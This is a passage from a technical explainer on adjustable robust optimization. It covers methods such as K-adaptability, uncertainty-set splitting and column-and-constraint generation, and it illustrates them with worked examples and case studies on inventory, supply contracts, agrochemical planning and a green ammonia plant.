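- With three, the worst case is 4 minutes on each, and the guarantee is 24 minutes. There are no other roads, so this is the adjustable optimum.

The second route provides three-quarters of the possible improvement. Waiting helps here only because the ambulance must take a single road, as with the buyer who had to place the whole order with one supplier.

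With two prepared routes, the uncertainty set divides into cases where the first route has the shorter delay and cases where the second does. The boundary between them, where the two delays are equal, is flat. *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* (Rezaei, Wei and Han, 2026) proves that flat boundaries are always sufficient when each plan's cost is affine in the data and the data do not affect whether a plan is permissible. If the constraints are uncertain too, the best region for a plan may be a union of several flat-sided pieces.

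If all the second-stage decisions are yes or no, there are only finitely many possible plans, so a large enough K gives the exact optimum. But n such decisions allow up to 2ⁿ plans, and the problem can be hard even when K is small. Postek and den Hertog (2014), in *Multi-stage adjustable robust mixed-integer optimization via iterative splitting of the uncertainty set*, credit Bertsimas and Caramanis with proving that choosing the best K plans is NP-hard. They also describe a method by Hanasusanto and colleagues that turns two-stage problems with yes-or-no decisions into mixed-integer linear programs. The size of these programs grows polynomially with K if the recourse is fixed and exponentially otherwise.

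### Splitting the uncertainty set

Postek and den Hertog start from the uncertainty set and divide it step by step, with one fixed plan for each region. Within a region, the later decisions don't depend on the data, so they can be whole numbers, and their coefficients can be uncertain. The steps are:

1. Solve the static problem for the whole set.
2. Find the worst-case points, which are the values of the data that prevent a lower guarantee.
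3. Cut the set with a flat boundary that separates some of these points.
4. Solve the problem again with a separate plan for each region, and repeat.

The two-shop example from the beginning shows why the position of the cut matters. The demands ζ₁ and ζ₂ are nonnegative and total at most one unit. Suppose the company now stocks the shops after seeing demand. A single plan for all possible demands must stock two units, and its worst-case points are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

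A cut along ζ₁ = ζ₂ separates the two worst-case points. Where the first shop has the higher demand, the second shop's demand is at most half a unit, so the plan (1, ½) is enough. The plan (½, 1) covers the other region, and the guarantee falls from 2 to 1.5. A cut along ζ₁ + ζ₂ = ½ leaves both points in the same region, so the guarantee stays at 2.

Postek and den Hertog prove this in general for continuous decisions, under a mild technical condition. Each region has a group of worst-case points. If later cuts don't split any of these groups, the guarantee stays the same. If no region has more than one worst-case point, the guarantee already equals the adjustable optimum, so splitting can stop.

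A solver's output identifies the worst-case points without extra computation. Along with the plan, the solver reports a dual value for each constraint. A positive value means that the constraint limits the guarantee, and the dual solution contains the data at which it does so. There may be several sets of dual values, each with different points, so separating the points from one set doesn't ensure an improvement. One of Postek and den Hertog's rules of thumb is to split a region halfway between the two worst-case points that are farthest apart.

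For the two shops, the region where ζ₁ is larger now has the worst-case points (1, 0) and (½, ½). The line ζ₁ − ζ₂ = ½ passes halfway between them. Cutting along this line and its mirror image gives four regions and a guarantee of 1.25. Eight regions cut the same way give 1.125. An affine rule is much better if the company can stock any amount, because stocking exactly each shop's demand never takes more than one unit. If the stock comes in crates of half a unit, however, the affine rule is unusable, and the two plans from the first split are already optimal because demands of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, need three crates.

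Duality is less helpful when some decisions must be whole numbers. For such problems, Postek and den Hertog suggest either separating the points at which constraints are almost tight or dropping the whole-number requirement when looking for worst-case points.

#### Splits over several stages

In a multistage problem, non-anticipativity requires the plans for different regions to agree until the decision maker can tell the regions apart. Suppose a shop places its second order after seeing u₁ and its third after seeing u₁ and u₂. With a cut at u₁ = 10, the two plans must share the first order but can differ from the second order on. With a cut at u₁ + u₂ = 20, they must share the first two orders.

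Postek and den Hertog add a restriction that makes it easy to track which decisions must agree. Once a cut has used the data up to period t, further cuts of the resulting regions must use data from period t or later. After the cut at u₁ + u₂ = 20, the method can't cut either region on u₁ alone. A cut on late data can therefore rule out useful cuts on earlier data. They suggest looking a limited number of periods ahead and cutting in the period where the worst-case points differ most.

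They tested the method on capital budgeting and lot-sizing problems from earlier papers. On small problems, methods closer to exact optimization gave better results. On larger ones, splitting gave comparable or better results in much less time. Problems with many stages remain difficult because, as Thomä and colleagues point out, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of stages. For example, splitting each of 12 monthly demands into high and low gives 4,096 regions.

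### Adding the worst scenarios one at a time

Two-stage problems can often be solved exactly without choosing any form of decision rule. Zeng and Zhao (2013), in *Solving two-stage robust optimization problems using a column-and-constraint generation method*, use a short list of scenarios and give each one its own copy of the wait-and-see decisions. Each new scenario adds variables (columns) and constraints to the problem, which explains the method's name. van der Vlugt (2021), in *Machine learning to support cutting plane selection in two-stage robust optimization problems*, sets out the steps:

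1. Solve the master problem, which includes only the scenarios found so far. Its optimal cost is a lower bound on the true optimum, since leaving out scenarios can only make the problem easier.
2. Keep the here-and-now decisions from step 1 and search the whole uncertainty set for the scenario with the highest cost after the best response. The resulting total cost is a guarantee that these decisions achieve, so it is an upper bound.
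3. Stop if the lower bound and the best upper bound are close enough. Otherwise add the new scenario to the master problem, with its own copy of the later decisions, and return to step 1.

If the search finds a scenario with no permissible response, the upper bound from that round is infinite. The new constraints then ensure that the next here-and-now decisions allow a permissible response to that scenario.

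Zeng and Zhao tested the method on location-transportation problems, in which a company decides which sites to open and how much capacity to build, then ships goods once it knows demand. In a small example, there are three possible sites and three customers, A, B and C. Each site can hold up to 800 units of capacity, and the costs are:

| Site | Opening | Capacity, per unit | Delivery to A, per unit | Delivery to B, per unit | Delivery to C, per unit |
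|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 18 | 22 | 33 | 24 |
| 2 | 414 | 25 | 33 | 23 | 30 |
| 3 | 326 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 27 |

Demand is 206 + 40g₁ at A, 274 + 40g₂ at B and 220 + 40g₃ at C. Each g is between 0 and 1, their sum is at most 1.8, and g₁ + g₂ is at most 1.2. Total demand can reach 700 + 40 × 1.8 = 772, so the company must build at least 772 units of capacity.

In the first round, the master problem contains no scenarios and ignores delivery costs. The cheapest choice is to build 772 units at site 1, which gives a lower bound of 400 + 18 × 772 = 14,296. Deliveries from site 1 are most expensive to B, then to C, so the worst case is g = (0, 1, 0.8), with demands of 206, 314 and 252. Meeting these demands adds 20,942 in delivery costs, which gives an upper bound of 35,238.

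The second master problem includes this scenario. Capacity and delivery together cost 51 per unit for B from site 1, but 45 from site 3. The solver therefore opens both sites, with 458 units of capacity at site 1 for A and C and 314 at site 3 for B. Opening the sites and building the capacity costs 15,250, and deliveries in the listed scenario cost 18,430, so the new lower bound is 33,680.

The next step is to search for demands that would make these decisions more expensive. The cost is convex in demand and never falls when demand rises, so only the corners of the set where total demand is 772 need checking. The most expensive of these six corners is the scenario already on the list. The upper bound is also 33,680, so the solution is optimal.

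| Round | Capacity at sites 1, 2, 3 | Lower bound | Worst demands at A, B, C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 772, 0, 0 | 14,296 | 206, 314, 252 | 35,238 |
| 2 | 458, 0, 314 | 33,680 | 206, 314, 252 | 33,680 |

The solver would have needed another round if it had chosen to build 252 units at site 1 and 520 at site 3. This plan costs the same in the second master problem, because supplying A costs 40 per unit from either site. But site 1 could then not cover a demand of 260 at C, and demands of 206, 306 and 260 would raise the total cost to 33,696. The solver would have had to add this scenario before the bounds met.

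Older Benders-style decomposition methods add only one inequality per round, which bounds the later cost using the dual prices for the latest scenario. Zeng and Zhao report that their method was an order of magnitude faster. It also doesn't produce a decision rule. Qi and Yang note that methods of this type find the best here-and-now decision and its guarantee but don't automatically give a policy for the second stage. The company in the example would have to solve a small delivery problem after seeing demand.

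### Where the exact method slows down

The search in step 2 is usually the hard part. With many customers, a budget set has too many corners to check, so the solver must find the worst one with a mixed-integer program that is NP-hard. Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage used affine adjustments to solve problems with 20 periods, 15 possible sites and 30 customers in under three hours, while an exact method had not converged after 48 hours. In their tests, restricted delivery policies were often enough to find optimal or nearly optimal sites and capacities.

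The master problem also grows in every round. The method in *An inexact column-and-constraint generation method to solve two-stage robust optimization problems* (Tsang, Shehadeh and Curtis, 2022) solves it only approximately in each round and returns to an earlier point when the approximation is too rough to improve the bounds. Choosing better scenarios can limit the growth. Van der Vlugt trained three kinds of classifier on customer demands from solved location-transportation problems to predict which scenarios would matter in new problems. With these predictions, the method added 8% to 24% fewer scenarios on average.

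Yes-or-no decisions in the second stage cause a more basic difficulty, because the worst case may no longer be at a corner of the uncertainty set. In the example of two shops supplied with half-unit crates, total demand at the corners is 0 or 1, and two crates are always enough. Demands of 0.6 and 0.4 lie on the edge between two corners and need three crates. A search limited to corners would therefore give a guarantee of 1 when the true one is 1.5.

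*An Exact Algorithm for Two-stage Robust Optimization with Mixed Integer Recourse Problems* (2012) handles this with two nested loops. The outer loop adds scenarios, as before. The inner loop looks for the worst scenario against a list of yes-or-no responses, and adds a response whenever it finds one that would do better. The method is exact and takes finitely many steps, but it can be slow. Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023) write in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization* that column-and-constraint generation scales well when the later decisions are continuous, but that whole-number decisions quickly make the master problem very large and difficult.

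### Elimination and dynamic programming

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes continuous wait-and-see decisions from the problem altogether. Suppose a decision y has several lower and upper limits that depend on the data. A permissible y exists exactly when every lower limit is at most every upper limit, so these comparisons can replace y. The earlier example in which no affine rule works had the constraints

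|u₁ + u₂| ≤ y ≤ 2 − |u₁ − u₂|.

The lower limits on y are u₁ + u₂ and −u₁ − u₂, and the upper limits are 2 − u₁ + u₂ and 2 + u₁ − u₂. Requiring each lower limit to be at most each upper limit gives four inequalities, which simplify to −1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1. These hold throughout the box, so a permissible y always exists.

Eliminating every wait-and-see decision leaves an ordinary static problem, but the number of constraints can grow very quickly. If a decision has ten lower and ten upper limits, eliminating it produces 100 constraints, one for each pair. If half of these are lower limits on the next decision and half are upper limits, eliminating that decision produces 2,500. Another step with the same even split produces more than 1.5 million. A practical compromise is to eliminate a few decisions, delete redundant constraints and use affine rules for the remaining decisions.

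Robust dual dynamic programming is an exact method for problems with many stages, continuous decisions and data that vary independently from one stage to the next. It bounds the worst-case future cost as a function of the current state, such as the stock level. This function is convex, so straight lines that touch it from below give lower bounds, and lines between known points on it give upper bounds.

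In the previous section's two-week example, demand in the second week is between 1 and 3, and each unit left over or missing costs 1. If the shop starts that week with s units, its worst-case cost is 1 + |s − 2|. Suppose the algorithm has evaluated this cost only at s = 0 and s = 4, where it equals 3. The cost at s = 2 is then at most 3, from the line joining these two points, and at least 1, from the touching lines 3 − s and s − 1. Evaluating the cost at s = 2 gives 1, so both bounds there become 1.

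In each iteration, the algorithm moves forward through the stages, using the lower bounds to choose decisions and the upper bounds to choose the worst-case data. It then moves backward and improves both bounds at the states it visited. It does not have to list all possible histories, and it tends to refine the bounds only where they affect the best policy.

### How hard discrete two-stage problems are

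Problems with only yes-or-no choices are harder in terms of computational complexity. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* studies problems in which the decision maker builds a solution in stages while an adversary blocks a limited number of elements. For example, a planner commits to part of a delivery tour, the adversary closes a few roads, and the planner must complete the tour on the remaining roads.

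With two stages, the question is whether there is a first choice such that, for every set of closures, there is a way to finish. Two-stage problems of this kind are complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, two levels above ordinary integer programs. Unless the hierarchy collapses, they cannot in general be translated into integer programs of manageable size. If the number of stages is part of the input, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

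The result covers 26 classical problems, including knapsack, vertex cover, Steiner tree and a version of facility location. The proof works because many textbook reductions between NP-complete problems preserve the structure of solutions. Each element of a solution to one problem corresponds to particular elements of a solution to the other, so a game of choosing and blocking elements carries over. Earlier papers proved such results one problem at a time. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical problems of moderate size can still be solved.

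### Learning where to split

Exact K-adaptability also reaches its limits quickly. Rezaei and colleagues report that in a capital budgeting problem with 30 projects, four unknown numbers and four prepared plans, existing exact methods hit a two-hour time limit in most cases. Since a small number of plans is itself an approximation, they argue that a rough solution with more plans may be better than an exact one with fewer. Their method has four steps:

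1. Take a sample of scenarios and assign each one to one of K plans. This can be done with a mixed-integer program, or faster by alternately choosing the best plan for each scenario and the best plan for each group of scenarios.
2. Train a classifier on these assignments. Its boundaries divide the whole uncertainty set into regions.
3. Solve a separate robust problem for each region, in parallel.
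4. If time allows, alternate between adjusting the boundaries and the plans.

The classifier's mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee, because step 3 requires each plan to work throughout its region. Poor boundaries only make the plans more expensive.

Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with an existing heuristic by Subramanyam and colleagues, which adds one plan at a time. They used ten random problems of each size for shortest paths and capital budgeting, and also tested a project-scheduling problem. The table shows their results for a version that uses the faster assignment method, a linear classifier and only the first three steps:

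| Problem | Measure | Existing heuristic | Learned regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 100 nodes | Share of the gap between static and adjustable optimum closed | 96% in 2,378 seconds | 15% in 108 seconds |
| Capital budgeting, 50 projects | Increase in guaranteed profit over a static plan | 82% in 8,696 seconds | 85% in 21 seconds |
| Scheduling, 151 tasks | Reduction in guaranteed duration from a static plan | 0% in 1 second | 2% in 10 seconds |

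The learned regions did best in capital budgeting. With 5,000 projects, this version still raised the guaranteed profit by 74% in 30 seconds. Using the mixed-integer program in step 1 raised it by 117% but took 23 minutes. The table of results has no figures for the existing heuristic beyond 50 projects.

On the shortest-path problems, the existing heuristic was slower but far better. The fourth step narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. On problems with 100 nodes, that step raised the share of the gap closed from 15% to 30% and added 21 minutes to the running time.

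In the scheduling problem, the existing heuristic did not improve the guarantee because it adds plans one by one and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, while an improvement requires several new plans that together cover the whole uncertainty set. The learned regions improved the guarantee, but by much less than is possible. The largest version has 50 pairs of parallel tasks, and the tasks in each pair take ξ and 1 − ξ. Each pair therefore takes ½ + |ξ − ½|, and the uncertainty set limits the sum of the terms |ξ − ½| to ½. With full adjustment, the project takes at most 25.5, which is 49% less than the 50 guaranteed by a static plan. The best reduction from the first three steps was 3.7%.

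The number of unknown quantities helps explain this. For convex problems with continuous later decisions that meet some regularity conditions, Rezaei and colleagues prove that the gap to the adjustable optimum shrinks at least as fast as K^(−1/n), where K is the number of plans and n is the number of unknown quantities. At that rate, halving the gap takes 2ⁿ times as many plans, which is 16 times as many for the four unknown quantities in capital budgeting and about 10¹⁵ times as many for the 50 in the scheduling problem.

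## Measured savings and the effect of re-planning

Most of the results so far compare worst-case guarantees. But the worst case seldom happens, so a company also needs to know what a policy will cost in an ordinary year. Ben-Tal and colleagues looked at both costs in the 2004 paper that introduced affine rules. A later re-run of their experiment showed that policies with the same guarantee can have very different average costs.

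### The production-inventory experiment

The experiment uses the earlier RSOME example, which has three factories and one warehouse. It covers 24 periods of two weeks each. In LROPT's version, each factory can make up to 567 units per period and 13,600 per year. Production costs differ between the factories and change over the year. The RSOME example let demand differ from the seasonal forecast by up to 20%, and the 2004 paper also tested limits of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

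A fixed production plan is possible only at the lowest of these four error levels. The forecasts add up to 24,000 units, so errors of 2.5% can spread the final stock level over a range of 1,200 units, which fits between the warehouse's limits, 1,500 units apart. With errors of 5%, the range is 2,400 units, which is too wide. Affine rules meet the limits at all four levels because production can respond to past demand.

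Ben-Tal and colleagues estimated average costs by simulating 100 random demand paths. De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2016), in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, repeated the experiment and calculated the averages exactly. Under affine rules, the total cost in this problem is an affine function of demand, so the average cost equals the cost at average demand, which they took to be the forecast.

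They found that the problem has several optimal affine policies at every level of uncertainty. The table shows the average costs of three of them: the one with the lowest average, the one their solver returned first, and the one with the highest average. All three have the guaranteed cost shown in the second column.

| Demand uncertainty | Guaranteed cost | Average cost, best policy | Average cost, first policy returned | Average cost, worst policy |
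|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 35,105 | 33,932 | 35,105 | 35,105 |
| 5% | 36,389 | 34,073 | 35,953 | 36,389 |
| 10% | 38,990 | 34,416 | 38,136 | 38,990 |
| 20% | 44,273 | 35,077 | 40,174 | 42,766 |

At 20% uncertainty, the worst policy costs 21.9% more than the best on average, and 59.4% more on the demand path where they differ most. The first policy the solver returned costs 14.5% more on average. The averages in the 2004 paper match those of the best policy, although the paper doesn't mention any special step to find it. De Ruiter and colleagues tried several solver algorithms and settings, but none produced a comparably good policy in a single run.

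These differences can distort estimates of how much waiting is worth. At 2.5% uncertainty, the static plan costs 35,279 whatever the demand. On average, the worst adjustable policy costs only 0.5% less than that and the best costs 3.8% less, so an estimate based on the worst policy would make waiting seem hardly worthwhile.

As uncertainty increases from 2.5% to 20%, the best policy's average cost also rises much less than its guaranteed cost, by 3% compared with 26%.

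### Why optimal policies can be wasteful

An optimal policy can waste money whenever the worst case doesn't occur, like the earlier buyer who always split the order between two suppliers. The same thing happens in the production problem. The guaranteed cost of an affine policy is its cost at the forecast demand plus the most that deviations from the forecast can add. For the two extreme policies at 20% uncertainty, these amounts are:

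| Policy | Cost at forecast demand | Most that deviations can add | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 35,077 | 9,196 | 44,273 |
| Worst | 42,766 | 1,507 | 44,273 |

The solver minimises only the last column, so its objective does not favour the first policy. At uncertainty levels up to 10%, the company pays the full guaranteed amount under the worst policy, even when demand is favourable.

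To choose among the tied policies, de Ruiter and colleagues recommend the two-step method that RSOME uses. The first step minimises the worst-case cost, and the second minimises the cost at the forecast demand without letting the worst-case cost rise. The second problem is still a linear program. Maximising instead of minimising in the second step gives the worst policy in the tables, so a modeller can compare the two results to see how much the choice of policy matters.

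Another option is to minimise the average cost directly and require only that production and stock stay within their limits for every possible demand. At 20% uncertainty, the resulting policy has an average cost of 35,066 and a worst-case cost of 44,298. Compared with the two-step policy, it saves 11 on average and costs 25 more in the worst case. A company facing this problem can therefore have a nearly optimal average cost and a nearly optimal worst-case cost at the same time. De Ruiter and colleagues also found that only one affine policy minimises the average cost in this problem.

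### Pareto robust policies

De Ruiter and colleagues call a robust solution Pareto robustly optimal if it meets the stricter standard mentioned earlier. No other robust solution can do at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. They credit Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis with showing that some optimal robust solutions don't meet this standard. The two-step method is similar to the one Iancu and Trichakis used to find solutions that meet it.

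In the production problem, no other affine policy can dominate the two-step policy by never costing more and sometimes costing less. Suppose one did. The difference between the two policies' costs would be an affine function of demand. If the other policy cost less at some demand path but the same at the forecast, it would cost more at the opposite path, where every deviation from the forecast has the opposite sign. That path is also in the uncertainty set, so this contradicts the assumption. The other policy would therefore have to cost less at the forecast as well, and step 2 would have found it.

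A nonlinear policy may still be better. De Ruiter and colleagues give an example that amounts to the following. A company chooses an investment x between 0 and 1, which earns ax, where a is an unknown number between 0 and 1. After seeing a second unknown number b, also between 0 and 1, the company collects an income w, which can be at most b + b². Both a and b may turn out to be 0, so no policy can guarantee a profit above 0. The table shows six policies that all guarantee exactly 0, with averages for uniformly distributed a and b:

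| Type of policy | Investment x | Income w | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Static | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine | 1 | b | 1.00 |
| Affine | 0 | b/2 | 0.25 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | b + b² | 1.33 |
| Nonlinear | 0 | b³/2 | 0.13 |

The better static policy earns twice as much on average as the worse affine one, so comparing an arbitrary optimal solution of each type could suggest that adjustable planning makes results worse. The best affine policy earns a quarter less on average than the best nonlinear one, even though affine rules are optimal for the worst-case guarantee.

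### Re-planning in every period

A company doesn't have to follow a policy for the whole year. With a folding horizon, it solves the problem again in each period with the latest information, carries out only the current decision and discards the rest of the plan. De Ruiter and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated demand paths, choosing the best, first or worst optimal policy every time they solved the problem. The results at 20% uncertainty were:

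| Optimal policy chosen | Average cost if followed all year | Average cost with re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 35,077 | 34,495 |
| First returned | 40,174 | 34,517 |
| Worst | 42,766 | 34,532 |

Re-planning almost removes the cost differences between the policies. The average costs in the last column are within about 0.1% of each other, and the largest difference on any single demand path, across all levels of uncertainty, was 0.7%. Re-planning reduces the cost of the worst policy by about 19% but that of the best by less than 2%, so most of its apparent benefit comes from correcting waste that a second optimization at the start would also have avoided.

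To find out why the differences disappear, de Ruiter and colleagues held the guarantee fixed and calculated the smallest and largest amounts each factory could produce in the current period. The two amounts were equal in every period except 6 and 18, depending on the factory. The tied policies therefore differ mainly in their instructions for later periods, and re-planning replaces these instructions before the company acts on them.

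Re-planning also changes which waste affects the guarantee. A policy chosen in January can waste money after low spring demand without raising its worst-case cost, because the worst case involves a different level of spring demand. Once spring demand has turned out to be low, re-planning considers only the worst case that can follow, and the same waste would raise that cost.

De Ruiter and colleagues advise checking for ties even when a company plans to re-optimize. The original policy may have to serve as a backup if hardware or software fails, which matters in critical systems such as power networks. Decisions may also come too quickly to re-optimize between them, or the policy may run on simple equipment, such as a traffic light controller, that can evaluate a formula but can't solve a large optimization problem.

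### Ties in the first decision

Re-planning can't correct a decision already carried out. In the investment example, the company can still collect the full income b + b² after seeing b, but if it chose x = 0 at the start, it has lost the earnings from a.

De Ruiter and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can open only one of two facilities. Total demand is at most one unit, but the company doesn't know which customers will want it. Delivery to the most remote customer costs 10 per unit from either facility. All the other customers are closer to both facilities and cheaper to supply from facility 2 than from facility 1.

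For example, suppose there are three customers, with these delivery costs per unit:

| Facility | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C (remote) | Guaranteed cost, adjustable | Guaranteed cost, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

If the company plans deliveries after seeing demand, the worst case is a full unit of demand from customer C, which costs 10 to serve from either facility. The two facilities therefore tie in the adjustable model, and the solver may choose either one. If it chooses facility 1 and the demand comes from customer A, the company pays 8 instead of the 2 it would have paid from facility 2. Re-planning the deliveries doesn't help, because facility 1 is already open when the company learns the demand.

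The static model gives a much worse guarantee because its plan must send a full unit to every customer in case the demand appears there. But because the plan includes the costs of all three customers, it opens facility 2. If the company re-plans the deliveries after seeing demand, it pays as little as if it had known the demand from the beginning. An adjustable model can thus give a more accurate guarantee and still lead to a worse first decision.

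The two-step method avoids this problem. If the forecast is a third of a unit for each customer, the expected cost is 8.67 with facility 1 and 4.67 with facility 2, so step 2 selects facility 2, as it would for any forecast with some demand from customer A or B. Opening facility 1 is not Pareto robustly optimal, since facility 2 never costs more and is cheaper whenever A or B orders anything.

### Updating the uncertainty set

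Each time a company re-plans, it needs an uncertainty set for the data that are still unknown. The original multistage model implies that this set should contain all the values that, together with the data observed so far, form a point in the original set. Suppose the original set is a budget set that allows the equivalent of five full deviations in 12 months, and demand deviates by the full amount in each of the first three months. The remaining nine months then have a budget of two. A planner who resets the budget to five is solving a different problem from the one that produced the original plan.

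Under the model's own updating rule, re-planning can't raise the worst-case total cost, because the rest of the old policy is still available and still works for all the remaining possibilities. In the production experiment, demand in each period has its own interval, so past demand doesn't affect the range of possible demand in later periods.

Delage and Iancu connect this to time consistency, which requires a decision maker's planned responses to match what they will prefer when the time comes. For example, an investor has inconsistent preferences if they plan to buy $100 of shares when the price rises above $3, but no longer want that amount once it does.

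They show what can go wrong in a problem with two orders. A unit costs $1 in the first period and $4 in the second, and each unit of demand unmet at the end costs $10. Storage is free. Demand in each period is expected to be 1 unit and can range from 0 to 2, but the amounts by which demand exceeds 1 can total at most 1 unit over the two periods, so total demand is at most 3.

The best plan is to order 3 units immediately and none later, which costs $3 whatever the demand. If first-period demand is 2, the company has 1 unit left. Under the original model, the excess demand has already occurred, so second-period demand can be at most 1 and the company doesn't need to order more.

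But the manager may no longer believe this. If second-period demand of 2 units now seems possible, it makes sense to buy another unit for $4 to avoid a possible penalty of $10. The company then pays $7 in total, more than twice the guarantee, even if second-period demand turns out to be 1 or less and the original plan would have cost $3. Ordering 4 units at the start would have cost $4 and made the second order unnecessary.

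Whether the manager should change the set depends on why total demand was limited in the first place. Delage and Iancu compare two versions of a coffee stand, with one unit equal to 100 cups. In the first, the stand stays in one hotel all morning. The hotel has at most 300 guests, and few buy two cups, so after selling 200 cups early, the owner can reasonably expect to sell no more than 100 later. In the second, the stand moves to another hotel at 9 a.m. The owner may have assumed a total of at most 300 cups because high demand at both hotels seemed unlikely. But if the two demands are independent, high sales at the first hotel are no reason to expect lower sales at the second.

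If the owner knows in advance that the later uncertainty set will be different, the first decision should allow for it. Delage and Iancu formulate this as a bilevel problem, in which the owner chooses the first order assuming that the second will minimise the worst-case cost over the set in use at that time. In the example, if the later set always allows second-period demand of up to 2 units, the best first order is 4 units, which guarantees a cost of at most $4. If the later set is the one the original model implies, the bilevel problem reduces to the ordinary adjustable problem.

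### Contracts between retailers and suppliers

In 2005, Aharon Ben-Tal, Boaz Golany and colleagues applied affine rules to flexible contracts between a retailer and a supplier. The retailer commits to a schedule of orders in advance and can later depart from it at a cost. The commitments are here-and-now decisions, while the actual orders can depend on past demand.

Delage and Iancu report that affine rules were suboptimal in only 2 of 300 simulated cases. In a slightly modified version of the model, which appeared later in a textbook, affine rules were optimal in every case tested. These simulations compared affine rules with the best possible policy, so they show how little is lost by using affine rules, but not how much a retailer would save by switching from its usual way of ordering.

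### Planning at an agrochemical company

*Decision support for sales and operations planning under asymmetric power* (Löffel, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026) does include a baseline close to a company's usual practice. The researchers worked with a company that sells crop protection products, such as herbicides and fungicides, worldwide. Farmers use these products for only a few weeks a year, and demand depends on the weather and crop prices. Production capacity is limited and supply takes a long time, so the company has to build up stock before each season.

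Once a year, the sales and supply chain departments agree on the volumes that the supply chain will guarantee for each month of the next two years. The head of the business unit limits how much money can be invested in stock. Sales managers earn more when they generate more profit margin, so they want high guarantees. Supply chain managers receive a fixed bonus if they deliver the guaranteed volumes and keep stock within the limit.

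The model chooses the guarantees that minimise the expected margin lost on demand that the guaranteed volumes don't cover, while keeping the worst-case value of the stock within the limit. It calculates this value with affine rules that adjust production and shipments in response to earlier sales, which are reported after a delay of one to three months.

For the baseline, Löffel and colleagues guaranteed the same percentage of the forecast for every product, region and month, and set this percentage as high as the stock limit allowed. They describe this as the closest of their benchmarks to what the company does now. The data covered the company's 15 most important active ingredients, each sold in up to four regions, and past forecast errors determined the range of possible demand. With a reporting delay of one month, the expected lost margins, in normalised units, were:

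| Stock limit | Same percentage for all products | Optimized guarantees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 777.0 | 637.3 | 18% |
| Medium | 267.1 | 189.6 | 29% |
| High | 55.2 | 37.7 | 32% |

The percentage reduction is largest with the high stock limit, where there is the least to save. The optimized guarantees save 17.5 units there, compared with about 140 with the low limit. Longer reporting delays made the percentage reductions smaller, and the lowest was 15%. All of these figures are calculations based on company data, not results from a planning round in which the company used the model.

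The reduction of up to 32% also isn't a measure of what waiting is worth. It comes from setting different guarantees for different products and regions, with more volume for those that have high margins, low stock costs and predictable demand. To isolate the effect of adjusting production later, Löffel and colleagues used artificial data for 18 ingredients in three regions and added a version of the model that fixes all supply decisions in advance:

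| Method | Expected lost margin |
|---|---|
| Optimized guarantees, adjustable supply | 935 |
| Same percentage for all products | 1,207 |
| Optimized guarantees, fixed supply | 1,770 |

Adjustable supply reduces the lost margin of the optimized guarantees by 47%. With fixed supply, even the optimized guarantees do worse than the simple percentage rule. The static model overestimates how much stock a given set of guarantees could require, so it keeps the guarantees unnecessarily low. In one test where the supply chain guaranteed the highest possible demand, the worst-case stock value was 7,179 in the static model and 3,767 in the adjustable model with a one-month reporting delay. Increasing that delay to three months raised the adjustable model's figure to 4,776.

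The company had previously tried a planning model that maximised its total profit. Löffel and colleagues report that it never came into regular use, particularly because the sales department resisted the plans it produced. They therefore designed the new model around the existing incentives and division of power, and did not examine whether a different arrangement would be better for the company as a whole.

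### Running a green ammonia plant

The ammonia study by Zhu and colleagues compares static and affine plans when the model recalculates both every six hours. The plant is part of a $7 billion project by OCP Group, a Moroccan fertiliser producer, and should make a million tonnes of ammonia a year, or about 2,740 tonnes a day. The reactor must always run above a minimum load. When solar and wind power fall short, the plant can buy electricity from the grid, but the model heavily penalises this.

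Zhu and colleagues simulated a year of operation with weather data they had not used to design the plant. They generated the forecasts by adding random errors to the actual solar and wind output. The errors were larger for wind than for solar and grew with the length of the forecast. The number Ω sets the size of the uncertainty set, and Ω = 0 means the plan ignores forecast errors.

| Ω | Ammonia per day, static (tonnes) | Ammonia per day, affine (tonnes) | Grid power, static (MW) | Grid power, affine (MW) |
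|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,959 | 2,959 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| 1 | 2,744 | 2,921 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2,496 | 2,854 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 2,237 | 2,754 | 2.8 | 37.6 |

Even without affine rules, taking forecast errors into account greatly reduces grid power use. The static plan with Ω = 1 uses 84% less grid power than the plan that ignores errors, and produces 7% less ammonia.

At every Ω above 0, affine rules produced more ammonia than static plans, and at Ω = 3 the difference was 23%. However, the affine plans sometimes failed when forecast errors fell outside the uncertainty set, while the static plans never failed. The simulation skipped the six-hour intervals in which a plan failed, and the averages exclude them. At Ω = 1, the affine plans failed in 41.7% of intervals, so the figures of 2,921 tonnes and 5.3 MW describe only the rest. At Ω = 3, they failed in 0.3%.

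Comparing the two kinds of plan at the same Ω is also biased towards the affine rules, because the static plans run reliably with less protection. The affine plan with Ω = 3 and the static plan with Ω = 1 both produce about 2,750 tonnes a day, but the affine plan uses about four times as much grid power and still fails occasionally. The affine plan with Ω = 2 produces 4% more than the static plan with Ω = 1, but it uses twice as much grid power and fails in 8.7% of the intervals.

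Zhu and colleagues point out that re-planning every six hours lets the plant respond to new information, so their comparison measures only what affine rules add to that. They did not test rules that also use forecast errors from earlier hours, which might do better than their stage-wise rules.

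## Surprises outside the uncertainty set and inaccurate observations

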